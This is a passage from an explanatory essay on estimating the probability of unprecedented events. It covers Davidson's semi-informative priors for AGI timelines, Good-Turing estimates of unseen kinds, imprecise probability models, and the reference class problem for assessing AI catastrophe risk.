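People often argue that success is unlikely soon because researchers have tried for decades and failed. The formula shows how far those failures support that conclusion. The table compares what the chance of success within 16 years would have been in 1956, before any failures, with the chance after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | Next 16 years, seen from 1956 | Next 16 years, after 64 failures |
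|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years without success greatly lowers the estimate of someone who expected AGI almost at once, but hardly changes the estimate of someone who expected it to take centuries. A forecaster who gives a probability of 1.5% must have been about that doubtful in 1956, or must be relying on evidence that the method leaves out.

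The count of trials could start earlier, since people have wanted to automate their work since ancient times. If every year since 5000 BC is a trial, the chance by 2036 falls to about 0.2% whatever the value of f. Davidson objected that a year in antiquity was not comparable with a modern one, because technology was advancing so slowly. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern trials. Even with f = 1/2, the chance by 2036 was then still between 5% and 7%.

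There is one way for failures to produce a very low forecast. The forecaster can give some initial weight to "never", as in Haldane's calculation. Suppose she gives 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure were very improbable, so the failures raise the probability that AGI is impossible to over 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If she instead sets the first-trial probability f to 1/100, the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. In a reply on the forum, Davidson pointed out the odd consequence that a lower first-trial probability leads to a higher forecast. But to get the very low forecast, she must have believed in 1956 that AGI was probably very easy and otherwise impossible, with little in between.

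### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years measure effort poorly in a field that is growing quickly, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Each doubling of effort then contains the same number of trials, which suits someone who does not know even roughly how much work the task requires.

He set the new f so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would give the same forecast as calendar years. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as about 159 ordinary years and the next 16 as about 40, so with f = 1/300 the chance is 40/498, or 8%. The chance doubles instead of growing 2.5-fold because faster growth also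 means more trials have already failed.

His other definition was a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. To set f here, he needed to estimate how much computation was equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings in a period when total research effort had roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. GPT-3, the largest system when he wrote, had cost about $4.6 million to train. He estimated a 7% chance of AGI if the largest training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and a 13% chance if it cost $100 billion.

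Davidson also tried setting f from biology. One version assumed an even chance that AGI would arrive by the time a system used as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. It counted failures from 1956 and gave 12%. Another version used the much larger amount of computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. That made f lower, but the result was higher, about 17%, because he started this count only when a system had used as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. Developers had passed that level recently, so there were few failures to count. Averaging several such approaches gave 15%.

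His final estimate combined the definitions, with initial weights of 30% each on calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights by Bayes' rule, which reduced the weight on models that had given AGI a higher probability of arriving by 2020. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A set of sceptical choices, with f = 1/1,000, no weight on computation and 20% on impossibility, gave 1% by 2036, while f = 1/100, faster growth and mostly late start times gave 18%. He chose the initial weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% shows what he found plausible and is not a confidence interval.

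### The Messiah and the philosopher's stone

A method that gives 8% to something unprecedented might assign far too high a probability to anything people can imagine. Davidson discussed this objection in an appendix, using the coming of the Messiah and the discovery of the philosopher's stone as examples, and answered that such events call for different inputs. Neither is a central aim of any serious scientific field, so f should be much lower. People sought the philosopher's stone for centuries, which justifies an early start time, and few researchers work on alchemy today, so there are few new trials. The stone is also much more likely to be impossible than AGI, since human brains show that general intelligence can exist. For a project such as a city on Mars, which would give years of visible warning, he recommended forecasting the first clear signs instead.

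These answers are sensible, but each depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the inputs. Someone who entered f = 1/300 and a start time of 1956 for the philosopher's stone would get the same 4.2% as for AGI. Davidson also conceded that his judgements might not change if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet.

The second row of Davidson's table is a partial safeguard, because it considers many technologies together. He supposed that researchers in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and expected fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive within ten years. If f were much above 1/100 for all ten, the method would predict too many arrivals. He could not find a good argument of this kind against lower values. A better test would be to apply the method to each of the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and check its calibration.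 Davidson proposed this as future work, so his report does not show whether the method would have forecast past inventions well.

### Whether there was a first trial

It is unclear what the "chance of success on the first trial" refers to when a trial is a year of research, which is not much like a coin toss. The analyst chooses where one trial ends and the next begins, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many other inventions had to come first.

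Davidson dealt with the arbitrary length of a trial by choosing f and the trial length together. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance in the first 20 years of effort. With v = 1, f is then 1/181 if a trial is a year and 1/2,161 if it is a month. Either way, the chance of success within the first T years is T/(T + 180), so Ada and Byron, the two seismologists who disagreed because one counted decades and the other years, would now agree. Davidson also argued that we can drop the trials and treat the formula as a direct statement of belief about how much effort AGI will take. A belief that AGI has an even chance of taking more than 299 years is meaningful whether or not 1957 was a trial.

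The formula still makes success most likely in the first year, which is unrealistic. Davidson therefore tested models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own f, so that early success is very improbable. With the chance of AGI within the first century held at 25%, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. So the unrealistic first year matters less than it seems to, provided that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. If three independent ones were known to be missing after 64 years of work on each, the chance by 2036 would be only 0.8%, even with f = 1/2 for each. Davidson deliberately excluded this sort of knowledge, which can easily outweigh the prior.

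He returned to the trials objection in his reply to a review by Jeremy Strasser and the philosopher Alan Hájek. Reviewers also proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Some of these would make f far lower than 1/300.

Another academic reviewer disliked expressing the result as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a one-half probability of heads, although a person is much less sure about the second. That difference can affect decisions. Suppose that preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far off, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. If AGI is far off in four of five equally weighted models and near in the fifth, preparing has an expected value of 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone maximising expected value would not prepare. But someone who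 wants to limit her worst regret would, because she could lose at most 1 by preparing and 2 by not preparing. Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis and that comparing decision rules would take a more ambitious study.

In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with those where "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". Where the assumptions appear matters in a report like Davidson's, because a reader can accept all the mathematics and still reject the figure of 1/300.

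### The estimate after 2021

Davidson thought 8% was reasonable given no AGI by the end of 2020, so anyone using that estimate later has to account for the years since. He calculated that ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 would lower his central estimate for 2036 to 4.6%. On the forum, he gave about 4% if AGI is ruled out until the end of 2028, while Laplace's rule would still give 10%. An update would also need new figures for research and spending, which might raise the result again. The publisher now warns at the top of the report that some of its content may be outdated.

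Davidson also admitted on the forum that hindsight might have influenced him. When he chose f, he knew that AGI had not arrived by 2020. If this led him to a lower value, he counted the same failures twice and his range is too low. This problem affects anyone who sets a prior after seeing the record.

Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), said the most important parts of Davidson's method were the choice of reference classes and the adjustments for other kinds of trial. It put the median date for AGI implied by his report after 2100. A commenter in a later forum discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled that another Open Philanthropy report, based on the computation needed to match biological brains, had a median of about 30 years. The two reports appeared at about the same time, and much of the gap reflects what each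 allowed as evidence. Davidson's method counts GPT-3 as an amount of computation and one more failure to reach AGI, and ignores what the system could do.

Davidson's estimate also covers only the arrival of AGI. He thought the framework could in principle apply to other events, such as a socialist revolution in the United States, so an analyst could use the formula for a catastrophe, but not his values of f. His reference classes mostly record how often people achieved a goal, and very few people are trying to cause a catastrophe. The analyst would need a separate f based on accidents, misuse or the mechanism of harm. If she chose 1/1,000 a year, 80 years without a catastrophe would lower the chance for the next year only to 1/1,080. The chance over the next century would be 8.5%, compared with 55% under Laplace's rule, and the whole difference comes from the value of f.

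## Estimating the chance of a kind of event not yet seen or named

Laplace's rule works only for an event that can be described, because otherwise nobody could count the trials in which it failed to happen. Davidson could describe AGI before he estimated its probability, but the worst effect of a new technology may be one that nobody has thought of. De Morgan noticed this problem in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that someone who has seen several sorts of thing may imagine that there are "sorts not yet come out".

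*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) distinguishes an event that a person has never thought of from one she has assigned a probability of zero. A traveller who has never heard of giant pandas has no belief about them, not even that they are impossible, so when she meets one she has no prior probability to update by Bayes' rule. She can still get some idea of how likely she is to meet a new species from the animals she has already seen. She should expect more new species if almost every sighting so far was of a different species than if the same four species kept turning up.

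### Counting the kinds seen once

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, and Good published the method in 1953. They were estimating what statisticians now call the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines it as the total probability of everything that did not appear in the sample. It is also the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

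number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations.

Suppose a safety agency sorts a file of 100 industrial disasters into 20 kinds. Seven kinds appear once, four appear twice, three appear three times, and the other six account for the remaining 76 disasters. Dividing the seven kinds that appear once by the 100 disasters gives an estimated chance of about 7% that the next disaster will be of a kind not in the file.

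A thought experiment shows why this works. A clerk takes one of the 100 records out of the file at random and checks whether the other 99 include a disaster of the same kind. They will unless the record belongs to one of the seven kinds seen only once, so she has a 7% chance of picking a disaster that would have been new to the rest of the file. If the disasters are exchangeable, the record she removed could just as well have been the latest one, so 7% is a fair estimate of how often the latest disaster is of a new kind.

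The algebra gives almost the same answer. If kind j has probability p_j, it is absent from n independent observations with probability (1 − p_j)^n, so the expected missing mass is

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n.

Kind j appears exactly once with probability n × p_j × (1 − p_j)^(n − 1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by n leaves

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n − 1).

This is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations instead of n. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, because the last observation may have revealed a new kind. With 100 observations, the average excess is always less than 0.4 percentage points.

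Chance variation matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the average squared error, in the least favourable case, between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 100 disasters, the typical error is then about 8 percentage points, which is more than the 7% estimate itself, and for 10,000 observations it is 0.8 points. Very large deviations are less likely. With a sample of 100, the chance that the missing mass is at least 20 points above its average is at most e^(−4), or 1.8%, by a bound given in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

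Turing seems to have been the first to realise that the counts of other kinds can be informative in this way. Zabell illustrates the idea with a gambler who knows that a die is biased towards one face and that the other five are equally likely, but does not know which face is the favourite. In one record of 100 throws, face one comes up 20 times and every other face 16 times, so she guesses that face one is the favourite, with a chance of about 20%. In another record, face one again comes up 20 times, but face two comes up 40. Face two now looks like the favourite, and her best guess for face one is the average for the five faces other than face two, 12%. Laplace's rule would give face one the same chance in both cases, because it uses only the count for that face and the total.

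A related formula, due to Good and George Toulmin, estimates how many new kinds will turn up in a further sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as extrapolating expected discoveries. If the new sample is a fraction t of the size of the old one, the estimate is

t × (kinds seen once) − t² × (kinds seen twice) + t³ × (kinds seen three times) − …

For the agency's next 50 disasters, t is one half, and the formula gives 3.5 − 1 + 0.375, or about three new kinds. The later terms correct for new kinds that turn up more than once. If t is above 1, its powers grow and the estimate can fluctuate widely, so the formula is unreliable for a forecast much longer than the record. Biologists use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence, and Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used methods of this kind to estimate how many words Shakespeare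 knew.

### What counts as a kind

The Good-Turing estimate can itself be zero. If the agency had sorted its 100 disasters into five kinds with 20 cases each, no kind would appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero. The same happens when a technology has gone 80 years without causing a catastrophe. All 80 years are of the same kind, "quiet", so the estimate for any other kind of year is 0/80, which is no better than the plain frequency.

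The result also depends on how finely the agency sorts the disasters. If it describes each one by its exact cause, place and sequence of failures, all 100 are unique, and the estimate rises to 100%. If it sorts them only into fires, explosions and everything else, the estimate is probably zero. The categories therefore have to fit what the agency wants to know. For example, sorting fires by the chemical that burned may not help an engineer design sprinklers, but it will matter to a doctor treating the survivors.

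Even with sensible categories, the 7% is only the chance that the next disaster, if there is one, will be of a new kind. It isn't the chance of a disaster next year, and a disaster of a new kind might do little damage.

### De Morgan's extra category

De Morgan proposed a rule for new kinds in 1838, more than a century before Good's paper. For an observer who knows of t kinds in advance, De Morgan added one more category for anything not yet observed, and gave it a chance of 1/(n + t + 1) after n observations. He did not explain why this was the right number, and it was unclear whether the rule was consistent.

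Zabell derives De Morgan's formula for the chance of a new colour from an urn that contains t balls of different colours and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If it was coloured, she adds another ball of the same colour. If it was black, she adds a ball of an entirely new colour. After n draws the urn holds n + t + 1 balls, one of them black, so the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is 1/(n + t + 1).

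The black ball can also have a weight θ (theta), which makes it more or less likely to come out than an ordinary ball. If nobody names any kinds in advance, so that t = 0, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind becomes

θ / (θ + n).

A kind already seen n_j times has a chance of n_j / (θ + n) of occurring next. With θ = 1, the chance that the agency's next disaster is of a new kind is 1/101, or 1%. With θ = 7.5, it is 7%, the same as the Good-Turing estimate. The second value also fits the agency's file much better, since the rule then predicts about 20 kinds among 100 disasters, compared with about five if θ = 1. An analyst can therefore estimate θ from the record, but only if the record has some variety, because eighty identical quiet years would suggest a θ near zero.

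Zabell found a deeper justification in the work of the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. An observer can hold a prior about patterns, such as how common the most common species will be, even though she cannot hold one about a species she has never heard of. She only needs to record which observations were alike, for example that the first and seventh animals were of one species and the third of another. If she treats these patterns as exchangeable and adopts a prior that Kingman derived, she gets the formula with θ. Zabell calls this prior the canonical one for ignorance in such problems.

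The formula lowers the estimated chance of a new kind of event as the record grows. This suits a naturalist exploring one island, where all the species were present before she arrived, better than it suits technology, where inventions add new kinds of accident. A long record of disasters from the age of sail would have made the estimated chance of a new kind misleadingly small. Picturing inventions as balls drawn from an urn also requires assuming that the urn's contents stay the same. The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed a similar model in which the chance of something new does not fall to zero, but he had to choose the long-run rate.

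### A total that the record cannot divide

The agency's 7% covers every kind of disaster missing from its file. One kind might account for nearly all of it, or thousands of kinds might share it. Suppose an analyst worries about an accident with an engineered microbe, which is not in the file. If she lists ten unseen dangers and divides the 7% equally among them, the microbe accident gets 0.7%. If she lists a hundred, it gets 0.07%. The file supports neither figure, and in both cases she has left nothing for dangers she did not list.

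Most work on the missing mass concerns only this total. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* instead bounds the chance of each unseen outcome, using the rule of three and its extensions. If the analyst named a danger in advance and it was absent from 100 disasters, the upper limit on its chance is 3%. The total can still be 7%, because several unseen kinds can each have a chance below 3%. But the microbe's true chance could be anywhere from zero to the limit, and one might conclude that the record justifies only an interval.

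### Answering with an interval

The statistician Peter Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), accepted that conclusion. His example is a closed bag of marbles whose colours nobody knows. He argued that the estimated chance of drawing a red marble should not depend on how the possible colours are listed, because one may not be able to list them. Standard Bayesian priors for ignorance violate this principle, which is why Laplace's rule gave a higher total chance of catastrophe after the same 80 years without one when the analyst listed nine kinds instead of one.

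Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, uses a whole set of priors. Each prior is equivalent to s imaginary observations, where s is a constant that the analyst chooses, and the priors differ in how they divide these among the outcomes. If an outcome has occurred n_j times in n trials, and a prior gives it a share t_j of the imaginary observations, its estimated chance is

(n_j + s × t_j) / (n + s).

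The share t_j can be anything between 0 and 1, so the estimate runs from n_j/(n + s) to (n_j + s)/(n + s). Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, recounts Walley's example of six draws that come out blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the chance of red on the next draw lies between 1/8 and 3/8. Chel Hee Lee reproduces this interval in a software guide. Before any draws, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which represents ignorance of the chance.

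For a zero count the interval is

0 to s/(n + s).

After 80 years without a catastrophe, s = 2 gives a range from 0 to 2/82 (2.4%) for the chance of one in the next year. This range contains the Haldane, Jeffreys and Laplace estimates for the same record. It is the same for nine kinds of catastrophe together as for one, so listing more kinds no longer raises the total.

The main objection is that the interval can be too wide to help with a decision. Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%, and a range from 0 to 2.4% leaves that open. Over a longer period the range becomes almost useless. The highest chance of at least one catastrophe in the next hundred years comes from the prior that puts both imaginary observations on catastrophe, and it is

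1 − (80 × 81)/(180 × 181), or 80%.

The lower limit is still zero, and other evidence cannot raise it because the model uses only the counts. The upper limit depends on s, which the data do not determine. With s = 1, the upper limit for next year falls to 1.2%.

The model also gives the same interval to a danger that someone has described as to everything that nobody has described. In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin proposed an alternative that assumes nothing about the number of possible categories. They use separate symbols for a new category that someone has described and for one that nobody has. A catastrophe can move from the second group to the first simply because someone thinks of it.

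### When someone thinks of a new danger

Bayes' rule cannot describe that change, because it revises beliefs about possibilities already on the list, and here the list gets longer. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed that the possibilities already on the list should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose an engineer gives a new plant an 80% chance of running safely, a 15% chance of a fire and a 5% chance of a flood. A colleague then points out that it could also leak poisonous gas, and she gives this a 10% chance. The other three figures shrink to 72%, 13.5% and 4.5%, so a fire is still three times as likely as a flood.

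The rule does not determine the 10%, which is the number that matters most to someone estimating the chance of a newly imagined catastrophe. The engineer could have given the leak 0.1% or 60% and kept the same ratios.

Philosophers have mainly attacked the claim that the old ratios should stay fixed. Katie Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. He concludes they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which had not occurred to him. The party would explain the visit, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, but Reverse Bayesianism would keep that ratio the same.

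The ratios can also change when a person divides her existing possibilities more finely without adding new ones. In another of their examples, someone wonders whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. Because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

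A defender of the rule can answer that in these cases the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, leaving the old ratios unchanged, and then revises them because of what it implies. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since no new evidence prompts the second step. They accept that the ratio between two possibilities should stay fixed when the new one has no bearing on which of them is true. A gas leak may well have no bearing on whether a fire is more likely than a flood. But if the colleague had pointed out that the same faulty valve could cause both a leak and a fire, the engineer should reconsider the ratio.

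Another approach is to reserve some probability for "something else" from the start and draw on that reserve when a new danger is identified. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can always make sense of such a catch-all, because she would have to know the full range of possibilities to say what is left over. In their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, however, they accept a more modest version for someone who expects to discover possibilities that she cannot yet describe. They consider a policymaker deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. She might favour the plan in every outcome she can list but still reject it because there may be others she has not foreseen.

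For example, if the outcomes she can list have a combined probability of 93% and an average benefit of 10, the plan is worth trying only if the average loss from everything else is below about 133. A catch-all with a probability of only 7% can therefore determine whether the plan is worth trying, so she has to judge both how likely it is and how bad it would be. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who anticipate such discoveries, and gave values even to consequences that nobody can yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson interpret these values as measuring how much a person generally likes surprises. They think she can do better by using evidence, such as whether the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were mostly harmful.

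If someone later identifies one of those effects, the policymaker has to decide how much of the 7% to assign to it, or whether to assign it more than 7% and lower the probabilities of the listed outcomes as well. The number of kinds seen once gives only a total probability for all unseen kinds, so she needs evidence about how the effect would come about, or a record of similar cases.

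## Choosing a reference class for a technology without precedent

A record of similar cases helps only if people agree on which cases are similar. For a new technology they often disagree, and the choice of cases can change an estimate more than a thousandfold. By comparison, switching from Laplace's rule to the Jeffreys prior only about halves the estimate when the record contains no catastrophes.

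### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom attributes this to luck, not to particularly careful or wise technology policy.

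If people have drawn n balls from such an urn and none was black, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws at m/(n + m + 1). Nobody can put an invention back, but Broad's result shows that the formula also holds for draws without replacement.

An analyst using the formula has to decide what counts as one draw. Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies. Suppose one analyst counts only major inventions and gets 100, another counts every distinct technology and gets 10,000, and a third uses Bostrom's definition and gets a million.

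| Balls drawn so far | Chance that the next ball is black | Chance of a black ball while the total grows by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

The analysts nearly agree on the last column because those who count more past draws also expect more future ones. If the number of draws were going to double, all three would put the chance of a black ball at about 50%. But their estimates for a single ball differ by a factor of almost 10,000, and anyone asking about one technology needs the single-ball estimate. They also have to decide whether advanced AI counts as one ball. If it takes 1,000 separate discoveries, the analyst who counts 10,000 past draws should raise her estimate from 0.01% to 9.1%.

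Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states gain far stronger powers of policing and global governance. In his metaphor of invention as drawing balls from an urn, this means the urn contains at least one black ball. If no ball drawn so far was black and as many remain as people have drawn, Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance that a black one is among them. If nine times as many remain, the chance is about 90%.

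These figures should not persuade anyone who already doubted the hypothesis, because Laplace's rule assumes from the start that an urn of 1,000 balls has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of containing no black ones. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His remark about luck also depends on what is in the urn. If it never held a black ball, humanity would have the same record without needing luck.

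Bostrom admits that a plain urn is unrealistic and suggests some changes. Strings could tie some balls together, so that pulling out one drags others with it. 10,000 technologies might then amount to only a few hundred independent draws. The balls could also have different textures that give clues about their colour. Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 past balls were smooth and ten were rough, and that the next one feels rough. If texture matters, the estimate should use only the ten rough balls, which raises the chance of a black ball from 0.01% to 1/12, or 8.3%.

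It can also take a long time to find out what colour a ball is. Bostrom calls nuclear weapons a grey ball because making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines how history might have gone if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. But nine states still have nuclear weapons, and a large enough war could show that grey was the wrong colour. We have had even less time to observe the effects of the most recent inventions.

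### Rival classes for advanced AI

People who argue about advanced AI often choose a reference class that supports what they already believe. A passage on the commentator Richard Hanania's website gives two opposing examples. One side can point to about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and conclude that the base rate is about 0%. The other side can reply that a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times and was wiped out by it each time, so the base rate is about 100%. Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, call this "reference class tennis".

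The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives more weight to the record of past inventions. It argues that the mere presence of a new technology cannot raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of the size the post considers. It adds that base rates can help people see what is new about the present. For example, someone who defends the high estimate for AI has to explain which features of AI earlier inventions lacked.

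Another class consists of past predictions that some new technology would end the world. *On AI Doom* accepts that if every generation had expected the end and had good arguments for it, people today would be right to discount their own fears. But it questions whether earlier generations made well-reasoned predictions of extinction. If 50 such predictions failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1.9% chance of coming true. If only three of them had arguments as careful as those about AI, counting only those three raises the chance to 20%.

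The reference class can also be the whole history of our species. Beard and colleagues describe the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from our position in human history. One version gives a less than 2.5% chance that we will die out within the next 5,100 years. The time-invariant rule gives about the same result for a species that is 200,000 years old, since 5,100/205,100 is about 2.5%.

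The table applies Laplace's rule to these classes and two others. The rows based on years show the estimated chance of a catastrophe in the next hundred years, while in the other rows advanced AI is the next trial. The counts of 50 predictions and 100 inventions are round numbers for illustration.

| Reference class | Count | Estimate | Who has used it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of human existence | 0 in 200,000 | 0.05% | Some versions of the doomsday argument, according to Beard and colleagues | Advanced AI was absent in all these years |
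| Years since 1945 | 0 in 80 | 55% | Illustration only | Most of the figure comes from the prior |
| Major inventions | 0 in 100 | 1.0% | The passage on Hanania's website; *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues similarly | Most inventions could never have killed everyone |
| Technologies that transformed society | 0 in 2 | 25% | Davidson, but only to estimate when AGI will arrive | Two cases are too few |
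| Past predictions of doom | 0 in 50 | 1.9% | *On AI Doom*, which then questions it | Earlier predictions may have had worse arguments |
| Species with a more capable successor | **12 in 12 (not zero)** | 93% | The passage on Hanania's website | No species designed its successor |

The highest estimate is more than 1,800 times the lowest. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimates based on a zero count would fall by at most about half, and the last row's estimate would rise from 93% to 96%. Haldane's method of giving some weight to the possibility that the event never happens could lower the zero-count estimates much further, but it cannot lower the estimate in the last row, where the event has already happened.

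The estimates differ partly because the rows measure slightly different things. The estimate for a catastrophe in the next hundred years covers any cause, whereas the rows based on inventions or species estimate the chance of harm once advanced AI exists. If there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it this century, the 93% falls to about 46%. This adjustment is small compared with the gap between the classes.

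The dozen successor species are weaker evidence than a count of 12 out of 12 suggests. They all belong to one branch of the evolutionary tree, so they are hardly independent trials. In some cases, the earlier species may have gradually evolved into the later one instead of being wiped out. Engineers can also test, change and switch off a machine, which no early human could do to a rival species. But Bostrom thinks the technological superiority of modern humans probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals and Denisovans, who were separate populations.

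Other encounters also have counts above zero, though less extreme than 12 out of 12. Freitas Groff (2023) looked at the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, and at projected extinctions of mammals in general. The result depends heavily on which animals one includes. Most of Australia's largest land animals disappeared after people reached the continent, while most of Africa's survived. Bostrom also mentions the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, for whom European ships and weapons could count as a black ball drawn by someone else.

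The count for inventions can also change if the reference class is single societies instead of all humanity. Bostrom says that no human civilisation appears to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, but he discusses in a note two local populations that may partly have done so. The geographer Jared Diamond says that the Rapa Nui people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. In a sample of 50 societies, counting both cases would raise Laplace's estimate from 1.9% to 5.8%.

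Smaller disasters of the same kind are another possible class. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tried this with a published list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls followed a regular pattern, with larger attacks steadily rarer. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gave a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the data cover a thousandfold range of death tolls and the calculation extends them another ten-millionfold. If the trend line curved downwards even slightly, the estimate could fall by a factor of 1,000 or more.

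A similar calculation for AI, based on deaths so far, would probably give a very low estimate. But it would describe existing systems, and people mainly worry about more powerful ones. titotal also points out that nobody can reliably estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect an asteroid, even though the data on asteroids are much better.

### Why there is no correct class to find

In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer that has separate accident rates for young drivers and rural drivers should therefore look for figures on young rural drivers. If there are none, Reichenbach thought the insurer could draw no conclusion and should collect more data on that group.

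This advice does not help much with advanced AI, which would be both an invention and something more capable than the people who made it. No past invention has caused a catastrophe of this kind, while more capable species have often harmed less capable ones. No past case clearly belongs to both classes, so the narrowest class is empty and the frequency in it is undefined (0/0). Collecting data on that class would require building the technology first.

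Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects accounts that don't define probability as a frequency, though many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for those that do. A Bayesian who lets people choose any prior can avoid the question of which class to use, but Hájek objects that such an account gives no reason why a person's probabilities should guide her actions. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and someone who gives it 90% could both be consistent. If the Bayesian adds a rule that beliefs should follow observed frequencies, she again has to choose a reference class to decide which frequencies to follow.

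Hájek separates the question of what an event's probability is from the question of which probability someone should use. He answers the first by treating conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another, as basic. The chance of a catastrophe can then be 1% given that AI is an invention and 93% given that it is a more capable successor, without contradiction. He concedes that the second question remains. A regulator who knows that AI is both still has to decide what to do.

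*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It holds that people construct probabilities with models, so we should expect different mortality tables to give the same person different chances of dying. This explains why an event need not have one true probability, but it does not settle which table a life insurer should use to set a price.

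Insurers can deal with the reference class problem in practice because they make many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone estimates many probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether each group had as many accidents as expected and then adjust the groups. Nobody can check a reference class for AI catastrophe this way, because that would require many advanced AIs and a record of how each turned out.

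### The case for ignoring the numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a stronger conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no adequate basis and that governments should not use them. They do not object to making such forecasts as an academic exercise or to help companies make private decisions.

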